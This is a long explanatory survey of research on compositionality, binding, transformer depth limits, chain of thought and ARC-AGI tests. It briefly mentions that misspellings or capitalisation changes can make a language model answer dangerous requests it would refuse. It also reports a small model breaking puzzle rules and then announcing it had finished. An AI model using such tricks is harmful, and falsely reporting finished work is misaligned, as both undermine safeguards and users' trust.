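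Wu and colleagues then changed the 8 in a program to a different digit, ran the model on this second version, and copied internal vectors from that run into the original run. If copying the vector at one place made the model output the new digit, that vector must have carried the value. When the answer wasn't in the first two lines, the places where this worked mostly followed the chain, from the right-hand side of b = 8 to that of q = b and so on to the question. When they swapped only the components that seemed to encode a number, the answer changed as predicted in 92% of cases, compared with 87% when they swapped only those that seemed to encode a variable's name.

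Early in training, the model reached 56% accuracy, mostly by answering with the number on the first or second line. At the end of training, it still used the first-line shortcut when the answer was on the first line, and used the more general mechanism when it wasn't. The evidence was also weaker for chains of four assignments, where Wu and colleagues could trace the signal only partway.

*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) looked for binding in Llama3-70B, a language model with 70 billion weights that was not specially trained for the task. The model saw two examples of a pattern, such as "pen fox pen" and "sun cup sun", and then an incomplete third, such as "hat jar". These examples follow an ABA pattern, so the right continuation is "hat". Under an ABB pattern, it would be "jar". The tokens were random,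 so the model could not rely on familiar word associations, and it was right 95% of the time.

Yang and colleagues compared prompts in which the same word ended an example in different roles. In "pen fox pen" the last word repeats the first, and in "fox pen pen" it repeats the second. Copying activity from one prompt into the other shifted the model's prediction towards the other pattern, which should not have happened if that activity had encoded only the word "pen". The effect came from a fairly small number of attention heads, which are the separate attention calculations that run side by side in each layer. Heads in early layers converted words into abstract roles, heads in middle layers predicted which role came next, and heads in later layers fetched the word that filled that role in the current example.

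In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) studied when training produces such a mechanism. They trained small models on the same kind of pattern and computed the average internal vector for each role. They then subtracted one role's average from the vector at a single position and added the other's. The flip rate is the share of trials in which this swap made the model give the answer the opposite pattern requires.

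More varied training data raised the flip rate from near 0% with 200 training examples to 100% with 100,000. With a vocabulary of 100 tokens, going from two patterns to ten raised it from 5% to 95%. Changing the architecture made much less difference. Two modified transformers still reached 100%, a third averaged about 90%, and the mechanism's signatures appeared even in simple networks without attention. This is evidence that the transformer's design isn't what makes models fail to bind, at least on simple tasks like this one.

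The small transformers also solved the task with an algorithm, in Marr's sense, that differed partly from Llama's. They converted words into roles in a similar way, but then rotated their internal vectors to bring the right word into the output, where Llama had used two further sets of attention heads.

### Whether binding stays tied to training

In *From Basic Affordances to Symbolic Thought*, Hummel and Heaton (2025) argue that transformers lack the dynamic binding that symbolic thought needs. By their definition, binding is dynamic if a system can attach a filler to a role and detach it on the fly without changing how it represents either one. The lion fills the role "larger" in "the lion is larger than the monkey", and $2,000 fills it in "$2,000 is larger than $1,000". A system has to represent that role the same way in both thoughts, or it would miss what they have in common. Hummel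 and Heaton claim that transformers learn roles and fillers together and therefore depend on familiar combinations of them.

Hummel and Heaton use the example of a request for a picture of a tent on the wing of a plane that is parked on the wing of a seagull. Three AI models from 2025 merged the bird with the plane, put objects in the wrong places or added stray parts. People can easily imagine the scene, but drawing a scene is harder than understanding its description, and a model might represent the relations correctly and still fail to draw them. Hummel and Heaton acknowledge that the examples models fail on will keep changing, because developers can train on them.

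One of Li and Webb's experiments gives their claim firmer support. In some training sets, certain tokens appeared only in role A and others only in role B. When every token was limited to one role, models still scored near the ceiling on new problems of the same kind, but the flip rate fell from 98% to almost zero. The models had learned which tokens go with which role and didn't need to bind anything. When Li and Webb reversed the roles at test time, models with a vocabulary of 100 tokens failed, but those with a larger vocabulary did not, even when every training token had been limited to one role.

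Hummel and Heaton's claim can be read in two ways. The weak reading is that transformers learn to bind through training. This is true, but it doesn't count against transformers any more than learning to read counts against people. The strong reading is that a transformer can bind only combinations like those it has already met. The Llama experiment counts against the strong reading, since its random tokens are very unlikely to have appeared together in those patterns before. A transformer can also fail on unusual combinations for a reason other than being unable to bind them. Vegner and colleagues describe a transformer that got a new kind of problem wrong because it didn't use the variables it needed, even though its internal activity contained them.

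### Lake and Baroni's nonsense language

Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni published the best-known attempt to meet Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge by training alone in *Nature* in 2023. They invented miniature languages in which nonsense words translated into rows of coloured discs. Each language had four words that each stood for one colour, and three function words that repeated or rearranged the colours named by the words around them. If "fep" meant a red disc and "blicket" meant "three times", then "fep blicket" meant three red discs.

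In the main test, the three function words meant "thrice", "surround" and "after". "Red surround blue" gave red, blue, red. "Red after blue" gave blue, red. One colour word appeared in the examples only on its own. The query combined it with function words, so the solver had to apply what it had learned from the other colours to answer correctly.

Lake and Baroni used meta-learning to train an ordinary transformer. The network practised on 100,000 episodes, each of which presented a new language through a few worked examples and a query in a single input. Its weights were then fixed, so it had to infer each test language from the examples in its input. People took the same test without this practice. Lake and Baroni reported that the network matched or exceeded human systematicity, and they described one version as perfectly systematic. Another version was also trained on people's answers,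 including their mistakes, to imitate how people respond.

### Goodale and Mascarenhas's re-test

Goodale and Mascarenhas tested the supposedly perfect version of the network at three levels of systematic behaviour. At the first level, they kept the language and the examples the same and changed only the query. They tried each of 100 random queries with every assignment of colours to words. The network answered 51 queries correctly under every assignment, 24 under only some, and 25 under none.

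One failure came from a small variation on a query that Lake and Baroni had used successfully. When blue was the colour that appeared only on its own in the examples, the network could answer "blue surround blue after blue thrice" but often failed on "red surround blue after blue thrice". The correct answer is blue, blue, blue, red, blue, red, which the network gave in 46% of 4,320 trials. The figure rises to 70% if we also accept answers based on a second way of grouping the words, which the language's rules didn't intend. Shuffling the order of the examples, as Lake suggested, raised these figures to 64% and 86%. This improvement is also a sign that the network isn't systematic, because order should make no difference to a systematic learner.

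The second level concerns details that shouldn't matter to someone who understands the rule, such as which word stands for which colour. On the same query, the network was right 62% of the time when green was the colour that appeared only on its own and 16% when it was yellow. Shuffling the examples raised the figure for yellow to 41%, still far below the 76% for red.

At the third level, Goodale and Mascarenhas changed the rules of the language. Every function word in the original training had produced between two and eight discs. The network could learn a word that repeated a colour two to eight times, though it did worse with longer outputs. It couldn't learn one that repeated a colour nine times or gave it just once. When the rule fell outside the range, the network even failed to copy an answer that was already in its input. In a further experiment, they trained a new network on the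 same range but left out rules of length four, and it could not reliably handle rules of that length.

Woydt and colleagues independently found problems with the original test. If you ignore the particular words and colours, 179 of the 200 validation episodes used a combination of function-word rules that had already occurred in training, so a network could have done well partly by recalling familiar combinations. The network's success rates on its three worst episodes were 41%, 52% and 54%. In the worst, it kept confusing a word for "twice" with a word for "thrice".

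These results refute the claim that this network was perfectly systematic. They are weaker evidence about neural networks in general, because this one was trained only on a narrow family of languages. Li and Webb's results suggest that more varied training could have helped, although limited variety doesn't easily explain the network's failure at length four, since it had been trained on both shorter and longer lengths. Large language models have much more varied training, but Goodale and Mascarenhas point out that GPT-4, a leading model in 2023, scored only 58% on Lake and Baroni's task. That score is too old to show what current models can do.

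### Holding people to the same standard

Goodale and Mascarenhas acknowledge that they didn't give the re-test's new queries to people. They strongly suspect that people would do better, and for a rule such as "repeat once" this is very plausible, but nobody can tell from their data how many of the 25 hardest queries an ordinary person would get right.

Griffiths and colleagues, including Lake, had already argued in 2025 that neural networks now show compositionality comparable to people's when both are judged by the same empirical standards. They point out that critics often compare networks with an ideal of perfect rule-following that people don't meet either. For example, both people and language models are worse at judging whether an argument is logically valid when its conclusion conflicts with world knowledge. In Lake and Baroni's task, people used shortcuts that departed from the symbolic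 rules, and the network trained by meta-learning reproduced the variety of their answers better than purely symbolic models did. Griffiths and colleagues also cite combinations that are unlikely to occur in training data, such as a Shakespearean poem that proves there are infinitely many primes.

They still see a "compositionality gap" between networks and people, though it is smaller than ever. In some cases, a misspelling or a change in capital letters has led a language model to answer a dangerous request that it would otherwise have refused.

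Goodale and Mascarenhas reply to this kind of argument with the distinction between competence and performance. A person might stumble over "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" because of a bad experience with someone called Bill, which wouldn't be evidence of a poor grasp of grammar. Someone defending a network can offer similar explanations, but each has to fit the failure. Limited memory could explain a network's failure to repeat a colour nine times, but not its failure to give the colour once. People can often correct their errors with pencil and paper or a second attempt, which is some evidence that they already had the competence. Researchers could run equivalent checks on models by letting them write out intermediate steps.

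### What remains in dispute

Even a network that matched people on every test might not satisfy Fodor and Pylyshyn, who wanted to know why minds are systematic. Goodale and Mascarenhas think no current network with a generic architecture explains this. Li and Webb's work offers a partial answer: training tends to produce roles that are independent of their fillers when the data are so varied that memorising which token goes where no longer helps. This tendency doesn't guarantee systematicity, but Aizawa's objection suggests that symbolic theories don't guarantee it either.

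How far the ability extends in the largest models is also uncertain. Vegner and colleagues use a scale from the philosopher Robert Hadley. A weakly systematic learner can handle new combinations only if each word has already appeared in the same grammatical position. A strongly systematic learner can also handle words in positions where it has never seen them, including inside embedded clauses, and Hadley thought people were closest to this. Testing for strong systematicity requires knowing what the learner has seen. Outsiders rarely know this for large commercial models, which makes them the hardest to test, so the clearest evidence comes from small models.

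A harness could take over some of the binding. If a model translates a problem into a computer program, the program's variables hold their values reliably, however unusual the combination. But the model would still have to translate the problem correctly. If it confused the lender with the borrower, the program would contain the same mistake.

General intelligence plausibly needs enough binding to handle unfamiliar combinations, because a system without it would have to learn each combination separately. It is much less clear that general intelligence needs an architecture that makes binding errors impossible, since people sometimes mix up who said what to whom.

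## Carrying out long chains of dependent steps

The small transformer that Wu and colleagues trained could follow a chain of up to four assignments. Many tasks need much longer chains, in which each step uses the result of the step before. Examples include long multiplication and tracking who owns Anna's bike through a dozen transactions. The way a transformer's layers are arranged makes such tasks difficult unless the model can write down intermediate results.

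### Why a forward pass has a fixed depth

Suppose a model has 32 layers. Each layer updates the vectors at all positions at once and must finish before the next layer can start. A prompt of 10,000 tokens has a thousand times as many vectors to update as a prompt of ten, but every vector still goes through 32 layers. A longer input therefore increases the amount of computation done in parallel, but not the number of layers in sequence.

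Attention to earlier positions doesn't remove this limit. At layer 20, a position can read only what earlier positions held when they entered layer 20, and that information has been through only 19 layers. A result from the top layer can return to the first layer only when the software adds a new token to the text.

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, define a model's opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation it can do without interpretable intermediate steps such as a chain of thought. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) gives an upper bound of 21,235 on this depth for Google's language model Gemma 4 26B A4B with a text of 256,000 tokens. The figure is far larger than the number of layers because it also counts operations inside each layer. The longest useful chain of reasoning could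 be much shorter than this bound.

### Combining sixteen shuffles

Five cards lie in a row, and you have a list of shuffles to apply in order. Shuffle A moves the card in place 1 to place 2, the one in place 2 to place 3, and the one in place 3 to place 1. Shuffle B moves the card in place 3 to place 4, the one in place 4 to place 5, and the one in place 5 to place 3. If you do A and then B, the card that started in place 2 goes to place 3 and then to place 4. If you do B first, it ends up in place 3. The order matters, so you can't work out the final arrangement just by counting how often each shuffle occurs.

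The obvious way to combine 16 shuffles into one is to merge the first two, merge the result with the third, and so on. This takes 15 steps, each of which depends on the one before. But you could also merge neighbouring pairs, the first with the second, the third with the fourth and so on, which leaves eight shuffles. Merging neighbours again leaves four, then two, then one. This also takes 15 merges (8 + 4 + 2 + 1), but only four rounds, because all the merges in a round can happen at the same time.

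A transformer is well suited to the second method because each layer works on all positions at once. But the number of rounds still grows with the length of the list. A list of 1,024 shuffles takes 10 rounds, and a list of about a million takes 20. If each round uses a few layers, a model with a fixed number of layers will run out on a long enough list.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, proved that 4 × log2(n) + 5 layers are enough for a list of n shuffles, with the logarithm rounded up. By this formula, 21 layers are enough for 16 shuffles, 32 layers for 64, and 80 layers for about 262,000. A fixed depth therefore restricts this task much less than it might seem to, at least for a model with ideal weights.

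### The class TC0

There might be a cleverer method that needs the same number of layers for lists of every length. Computer scientists study whether such a method exists by comparing transformers with circuits, which are made of simple gates that take in ones and zeros. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate if at least one is, and a majority gate if more than half are. A NOT gate reverses its single input. A circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output.

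TC0 is the class of problems that such circuits can solve with constant depth and polynomial size. Constant depth means the depth stays the same however long the input is. Polynomial size means the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, such as its square or cube. Majority gates can be used to count, so TC0 includes problems such as deciding whether a list contains an even number of ones.

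Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, survey the proofs that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC0. The basic idea is to replace each part of each layer with a small circuit that does the same arithmetic, and then connect the circuits. Because the number of layers is fixed, the depth of the whole circuit is fixed too. The circuits need majority gates because attention takes averages.

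These proofs assume that precision, the number of bits in each of the model's internal numbers, grows with the logarithm of the input's length. Doubling the input then adds only a fixed number of bits. Unlimited precision could make transformers much more powerful, but no real machine has it. With a constant number of bits, a transformer is limited to a smaller class, AC0, whose circuits have no majority gates.

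The practical limit also depends on the conjecture that TC0 leaves out the shuffle problem, which most complexity theorists believe but nobody has proved. Kolaitis and Sengupta point out that it is still open whether TC0 contains every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time. If it does, membership in TC0 is hardly a limit.

Chen, Peng and Wu proved a different limit, without relying on an unproven conjecture, for a task in which a transformer has to apply as many functions in sequence as it has layers. But according to *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (Kurtulush, 2026), this result applies to a 28-layer model only once the prompt reaches about 10^(10^34) tokens.

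### What written steps add

A model that writes a chain of thought can use the slow method for the shuffles. It writes the order of the cards after the first shuffle, reads that line back, applies the second shuffle, and so on. Each line takes little computation, so the same number of layers is enough for a list of any length.

How much writing out intermediate steps adds in general depends on how many steps the model can write. Some of the proofs use an idealised form of attention, which puts all the weight on the position with the highest score, or splits it equally between tied positions. Real models use softmax attention, which gives every position some weight. In the results that Kolaitis and Sengupta collect, n is the length of the input and the number of layers is fixed.

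| Written steps | Attention | Precision | What the model can solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Softmax or idealised | Logarithmic in n | Only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to log n | Softmax | Logarithmic in n | Only problems in TC0 |
| Polynomial in n | Idealised | Logarithmic in n | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |
| Unlimited | Softmax | Logarithmic in n | Anything a Turing machine can compute |

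A logarithmic number of steps adds nothing beyond TC0 because it allows few enough chains for a circuit to check them all at once. For example, a model that writes one of two symbols at each step and has ten steps for an input of 1,024 tokens can write only 2^10, or 1,024, different chains. The circuit can check all of these and keep the one in which every symbol is what the model would have written. The number of possible chains grows only polynomially with the input's length, so the circuit stays within TC0. With 1,024 steps, there would be 2^1024 possible chains, far too many to check this way.

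A Turing machine is a standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. To simulate one, a transformer writes a token for each step, recording the symbol the machine wrote and the direction it moved. The text never shows the whole tape, so to find the symbol on the current square, the transformer adds up all the moves so far to get the machine's position, looks for the last time the machine was there, and reads off the symbol it wrote. Real models have a limited context window, so they can't continue indefinitely, but laptops have limited memory too.

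Several short chains can't always replace a long one. In *Let Me Think!*, Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) studied a problem in which a starting point in a network connects to one of two targets, and the model has to say which. They proved that a single chain of polynomial length is enough to solve it, while a majority vote over polynomially many chains of constant length does hardly better than guessing on large networks. The result about short chains assumes that the model has limited precision. It also relies on the conjecture that the complexity class TC0 leaves out some problems that a computer can solve with very little memory.

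### Looping layers and padding the input

Written steps are slow because the model has to produce them one after another. A looped transformer instead gets extra depth by running some of its layers several times before it outputs a token. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that one set of weights can handle shuffle lists of any length if the number of repeats grows with the logarithm of the length. Their design repeats a block of eight layers and ends with nine more. A list of 16 shuffles needs four repeats, or 41 layers, and a list of 1,024 needs ten repeats, or 89 layers. If the conjecture about TC0 is right, the same number of written steps would not be enough.

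Merrill and Sabharwal also proved that a looped transformer can work out whether a network contains a route between two points. It finds all pairs of points at most two links apart in the first round, then all pairs at most four links apart in the second, with the distance doubling each round. Ten rounds cover routes of up to 1,024 links. The transformer needs space to store its intermediate results, so they pad the input with blank tokens. A network of 100 points would need a million of these tokens.

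Padding a transformer's input with blank tokens lets it do more computation in parallel, but not more steps in sequence. In *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025), Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and polynomially many blank tokens can solve exactly the problems in TC0, a class whose circuits have constant depth. If its layers also repeat about log n times, where n is the input length, it can solve exactly those in TC1, whose circuits may have a depth proportional to log n. Repeating them (log n)^2 times gives TC2, and so on. All these classes belong to NC, the problems that can be solved very quickly with enough processors working in parallel. Most theorists believe that NC leaves out some problems that computers can solve in polynomial time, such as finding the output of an arbitrary circuit. A transformer could solve these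 with a long chain of thought, but it would have to work through them one step at a time.

These proofs assume idealised attention and logarithmic precision. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (Svete, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) shows that the results also hold for softmax attention, as long as a simple program can set the model's weights separately for each input length. Once the vectors are long enough to tell positions apart, making them longer doesn't let the model compute anything more. However, limiting precision to a constant number of bits removes the equivalent of majority gates.

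### What training can find

All of these theorems are about expressivity. To prove that a transformer can solve a problem, a mathematician chooses weights that solve it, but training may never find similar weights.

Looped transformers may be especially hard to train. Zhou and Lu (2026) proved in *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* that a looped transformer can do the work of many written steps inside the loop for each token it writes, if it starts with suitable information in its memory. They ran no experiments, but they suspect that pre-training alone might not teach a model to do this, because next-token prediction corrects only the tokens the model writes and not the unwritten steps between them.

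Merrill and Sabharwal tested how well transformers learn the shuffle problem through training. They trained ordinary transformers with 6 to 24 layers on 100 million lists of up to 1,024 shuffles, then recorded how many shuffles each model could track with 95% accuracy. Doubling that number took 4.8 more layers on average, close to the 4 in their formula. Doubling the length of the vectors instead, with the number of layers kept at six, added only about seven shuffles. This is good evidence that depth limits trained models as well as ideal ones. However, they used the best of several training runs for each size, and the models were trained only on shuffles. A language model that learns mostly from ordinary text may use its layers much less effectively.

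### Tests with and without a chain of thought

Kurtulush tested whether having models write out their steps helps most when a question needs many dependent calculations. The three models tested, Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-32B, are fairly old and have no built-in reasoning phase. Each model answered every question twice, once with room for only a short answer, usually 32 tokens, and once with up to 2,048 tokens to write out its steps.

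Writing out the steps raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, from 23% to 91% for the smaller Qwen model, from 40% to 94% for the larger Qwen model, and from 14% to 74% for Llama. Accuracy rose by 55 to 68 percentage points on MATH, a set of harder mathematics problems, but by 0 to 5 points on MMLU and ARC-Challenge, multiple-choice tests that depend more on knowledge.

The gains also depended on the number of steps. Without written working, the larger Qwen model solved 54% of the GSM8K problems that needed one calculation, 18% of those that needed four to six, and 7% of those that needed seven or more, a group of only 14 problems. With written working, it solved at least 91% in every group. When Kurtulush repeated the test with different names and numbers in the problems, the gains were still between 60 and 65 points, so memorised answers don't explain them.

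The results for programming are harder to interpret. A chain of thought raised the larger Qwen model's score on the HumanEval test from 62% to 85% but lowered the smaller one's from 74% to 46%. The 62% is also hard to reconcile with Kurtulush's breakdown by difficulty, in which the same model, without a chain of thought, scored no more than 29% in any group.

The arithmetic results fit the idea that these models run out of sequential steps in a forward pass. The TC0 theorems describe what happens as inputs grow without limit, and GSM8K problems have only about two to eight steps, so the results don't test the theorems. Kurtulush also acknowledges that writing more tokens gives a model more computation of every kind, so the experiment can't show that the improvement came from the order of the steps.

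### The Tower of Hanoi

A model can also fail at a long procedure when it has plenty of room to write. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, a widely reported Apple paper, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models on puzzles of gradually increasing difficulty. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs from one of three pegs to another, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one.

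To move ten discs, you move the top nine out of the way, move the largest disc, and then move the nine back on top of it. Each extra disc therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one. The shortest solution for n discs takes 2^n − 1 moves, which is 7 for three discs, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. They did well with a few discs, but their accuracy fell to almost zero at around eight or more. As they approached this point, they began to write shorter chains of thought, although most were well below their token limits. Putting the solution method in the prompt made no difference. In one case, Claude got through about 100 moves of the ten-disc puzzle but failed before move 50 with twelve discs, even though the shortest solution for twelve discs begins with the same 1,023 moves that solve the puzzle for ten. Shojaee and colleagues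 concluded that the models had not developed problem-solving abilities that generalise.

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written mostly by the AI model Claude Opus, blamed the design of the tests. The clearest mistake was in River Crossing, a puzzle about ferrying pairs of people across a river under rules about who may be left together. The puzzle has no solution for more than five pairs when the boat holds three people, but Shojaee and colleagues included such cases and counted them as failures.

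Lawsen also argued that models had cut their Tower of Hanoi answers short to save space, and quoted one that stopped "to avoid making this too long". But at about ten tokens per move, the full solution for twelve discs fits within a limit of 64,000 tokens. Lawsen conceded that most models failed before they reached nine discs, and suggested that the models had misjudged how much room they had.

When Lawsen asked several models for a short program that would solve the puzzle with 15 discs, they nearly always got it right, though in a small number of trials. This shows that they could state the method, but the program is a standard textbook exercise. A computer running the program would carry out the 32,767 moves, whereas Shojaee and colleagues had asked whether the models could carry out the moves themselves.

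Small errors could explain some of the failures. Lawsen calculated that a model that gets each token right 99.99% of the time has about a 37% chance of writing 10,000 tokens without a mistake. In an example from *BeyondBench* (2025), Qwen3-4B, a small model running without a reasoning phase, made 22 correct moves in a seven-disc puzzle and then broke the rules by putting disc 5 on top of disc 3, a mistake that a person moving real discs would probably have noticed. The model wrote another 40 lines of invalid moves and then announced that it had finished.

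*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025) tested whether long answers were the problem by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, starting each time from the current position. The model still struggled at around eight discs, so output limits can't be the whole explanation. Two copies of the model working together did worse, struggling from four discs onwards, often because they made legal moves that shifted the same discs back and forth. In solvable versions of River Crossing, the model reliably got 100 pairs across in a boat for four, which took up to 200 moves, but had much more difficulty with five pairs in a boat for three. The number of moves is therefore a poor guide to how hard a puzzle is for a model.

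The TC0 theorems don't predict the failures at eight discs, because a model that has written out its moves can look up where each disc last moved and then needs very little computation to choose the next move. The failures seem more likely to have happened because training had not made these models reliable enough at following a procedure. None of these experiments used a model from 2026, so they can't show whether current systems still fail. Anthropic's demonstration in which agents spent eight days building an operating system suggests that newer systems can carry out much longer projects, at least with a harness.

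### Whether written steps are the system's own

Someone who multiplies two ten-digit numbers on paper works out every digit themselves and uses the paper only for storage. Similarly, a chain of thought stores intermediate results that the same model writes and rereads. The surrounding software does none of the multiplication, whereas a calculator would do all of it.

Zhou and Lu's proof makes it harder to separate written steps from internal ones. In their design, a computation step can happen in the text or inside the loop, which they describe as "two placements of the same general-purpose computation". Anyone who counts the loop as part of the system's processing would need a reason to exclude the text. One possible reason is that the text might not lead the model to its answer, but judging that requires evidence about the particular model's internals.

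A chain of thought differs from notes on paper because it also does some of the work that people do in their heads. People can think about a problem for an hour without writing anything, while a standard transformer has to output a token after every pass through its layers. Each token also carries much less information than the vector it is chosen from. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, while the final layer's vector contains thousands of numbers. If the model can't put something in that vector into words, it has to work it out again or lose it.

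Other architectures could do more of this work without writing it down. DiffusionGemma, for example, produces text by revising many tokens at once over repeated passes. If people can't interpret what it passes from one revision to the next, its opaque serial depth could be up to 608,016, about 29 times the bound for the comparable Gemma model, according to *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*. If they can, the bound is 23,571, slightly above Gemma's.

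General intelligence seems to need a way to continue a computation for as long as a problem requires, because unfamiliar problems have no set limit on the number of steps. There is much less reason to think that all the steps must fit into one forward pass, since people rely on paper for many of their longest calculations.

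## Learning a new task from few examples

Writing out intermediate steps helps a model only if it can work out what the steps should be. Training usually teaches it the steps for familiar tasks, but for an unfamiliar task it has to rely on a few examples or on feedback. François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, which makes this kind of learning central to intelligence, not just one part of it. The paper argues that developers can obtain skill at any particular task by other means.

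### Buying skill with knowledge or data

Chollet wrote that developers can "buy" skill by building in knowledge or adding data. If an engineer solves an IQ-test question and writes the solution as a program, the program will answer correctly, but Chollet considered it no more intelligent than the ink and paper of a written proof. To use data instead, a developer could store millions of situations from a video game, each with a good move, and have a program copy the move from the stored situation most similar to the current one. With enough stored situations, the program would play very well. Unlike Block's lookup machine, it could handle slightly new inputs, but more data from this game would never help it play a different one.

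Chollet's real-world example was OpenAI Five, which trained on 45,000 years' worth of gameplay in the video game Dota 2 and beat top human players. When OpenAI let the public play against it, it took only days for people who weren't champions to find reliable ways to beat it. It could play with only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, whereas a strong human player can do well with a new character on the first try.

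Skill at chess is good evidence of intelligence in a person, because people aren't born knowing chess and have to use general abilities to learn it. In 1973, Allen Newell pointed out that chess involves planning and several kinds of learning, and he hoped that building a chess program would reveal how these work. But IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 without that kind of planning or learning, and the lessons its engineers learned applied only to similar board games.

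### Priors, experience and generalisation difficulty

Chollet defined his measure using the lengths of computer programs. Suppose the shortest program that does a task well enough is 1,000 bits long. A system's priors are the share of that program that the system's initial state supplies. If specifying the program takes only 600 bits beyond what is in the untrained system, the initial state supplies the other 400, so the priors are 0.4.

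Experience is the relevant new information that the system receives while learning, again as a share of the 1,000 bits. Lessons that supply 200 such bits count as 0.2. A fact that the system fails to learn counts again the next time, because it is still new. Steps count only until the system masters the task, which might take a fast learner ten steps and a slow one a hundred.

Generalisation difficulty measures how far a task goes beyond its training examples. Suppose the shortest program that does the whole task well is 1,000 bits long. If someone who had the untrained system and the shortest program that gets all the examples right would still need 300 bits to specify it, the difficulty is 0.3. Chollet illustrated the idea with a learner that sees two labelled numbers, −0.75 ("false") and 0.15 ("true"). The rule that positive numbers are true is short and fits both examples, but it fails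 if −0.1 turns out to be true. A longer program, which stores the examples and copies the label of the nearest one, gets −0.1 right.

A system's score on one task is its skill multiplied by the generalisation difficulty and divided by the sum of its priors and experience. Chollet weighted each task's score by the task's value to people and averaged the results over a chosen range of tasks. If we set skill and value to 1, the system in the example, with a generalisation difficulty of 0.3, priors of 0.4 and experience of 0.2, scores 0.3 / (0.4 + 0.2), or 0.5. A slower learner with the same priors and an experience of 0.6 would score 0.3, even if it ended up equally skilled. A system with the whole solution built in would score zero, because the task would have no generalisation difficulty for it.

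Nobody can apply this formula exactly, because no general procedure finds the shortest program for a task. Chollet therefore recommended comparing systems with similar priors to see which needs less experience to reach the same skill level.

### A puzzle with a red square and a blue square

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, was Chollet's attempt to build such a test. Each of its 1,000 puzzles gives about three examples of a coloured input grid and its output grid, and the solver has to produce the exact output for a new input. The puzzles need no language or schooling, only what psychologists call core knowledge, a basic grasp of objects, goals, small numbers and simple geometry that people may have from birth.

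Here is a simple puzzle of this kind, in which each grid is a row of eight squares. In the first example, red starts in square 1 and blue in square 6, and red moves to square 5. In the second, red starts in square 2 and blue in square 5, and red moves to square 4. Blue never moves. The test grid has red in square 7 and blue in square 2.

"Move red four squares to the right" explains the first example but not the second. "Put red just to the left of blue" explains both, and would put red in square 1 of the test grid. "Move red towards blue until they touch" also explains both, but would put red in square 3. Most people would probably choose square 3, because they expect a moving object to stop when it hits another. The examples alone don't favour that answer, so the solver needs a prior assumption about how solid objects behave. Chollet allowed three attempts at each test grid, partly because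 some puzzles are slightly ambiguous.

### How current systems search for an answer

The simplest method is in-context learning. Software converts the grids to text and puts the examples and the test input in the prompt, and the model writes the output grid. The weights stay fixed, and nothing searches through alternative rules or checks the answer before the model submits it. Griffiths and colleagues suggest viewing in-context learning as a form of meta-learning. A language model gets practice at learning as a by-product of predicting text, while Lake and Baroni's network got it from a curriculum they designed.

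A model that writes a long chain of thought can use it to search through possible rules. It might write "move red four squares to the right", apply this to the second example, find that red should have stopped two squares earlier, and try another rule. This check can fail because the model may misread a grid or apply a rule wrongly.

Program search makes the check exact by generating candidate programs, running them on the example inputs and keeping those that reproduce the outputs. Chollet proposed writing the programs in a special language with operations for things like objects and symmetry, then choosing between the programs that pass by how simple or likely they are. More recent systems let a language model write the candidates. One of these, SOAR, improves its programs by trial and selection, then trains the language model on the record of its searches. According to ARC Prize, the foundation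 that now runs the tests, this raised the performance of open-source systems to as much as 52% on ARC-AGI-1. But even an exact check can't distinguish "just to the left of blue" from "towards blue until they touch", since both reproduce the examples.

Other systems update their weights at test time. Before answering, the network trains on the puzzle's examples, searching for weights that predict the known outputs. CompressARC trains on a single puzzle, with no pre-training or outside data, and looks for a compact description of it. ARC Prize reports that it scored about 20–34% on ARC-AGI-1 and 4% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small transformer trained from scratch on the puzzles' own examples, with the test answers hidden. Training took an hour and a half on one graphics card, and by Vakde's own measurement the model also scored 7% on ARC-AGI-2.

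These scores are low, but Chollet's formula would raise the small systems' ratings because they started with so little prior knowledge. A language model could solve twice as many puzzles and still score lower on his measure if it needed enough relevant prior knowledge to solve them.

### From 3% to over 90% on ARC-AGI-2

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. By May 2025, the best score it had verified was 3.0%, by OpenAI's o3. In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5%.

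ARC Prize also runs a contest with strict limits on computing power. ARC Prize (2025) reported that the 2025 winner scored 24% at $0.20 per puzzle. A press release from the 2026 winner, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*, puts the top score in December 2026 at 91.25%. The winning system used open-source AI and had no internet access. Four teams passed 85%, the threshold for a grand prize that nobody had won before. The contest uses different hidden puzzles from the tests of commercial models, so the 91.25% isn't directly comparable with the commercial models' 92.5%, but high scores no longer depend on the largest commercial models.

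ARC Prize describes the puzzles as easy for people, which is true in a limited sense. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people who tried the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles scored 97% and 98%. For ARC-AGI-2, between two and ten members of the public attempted each puzzle, and ARC Prize kept only the puzzles that at least two of them solved. This shows that some people can solve each puzzle without training, but it doesn't show that a typical person would solve 92.5% of them.

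### ARC-AGI-3 and the two harnesses

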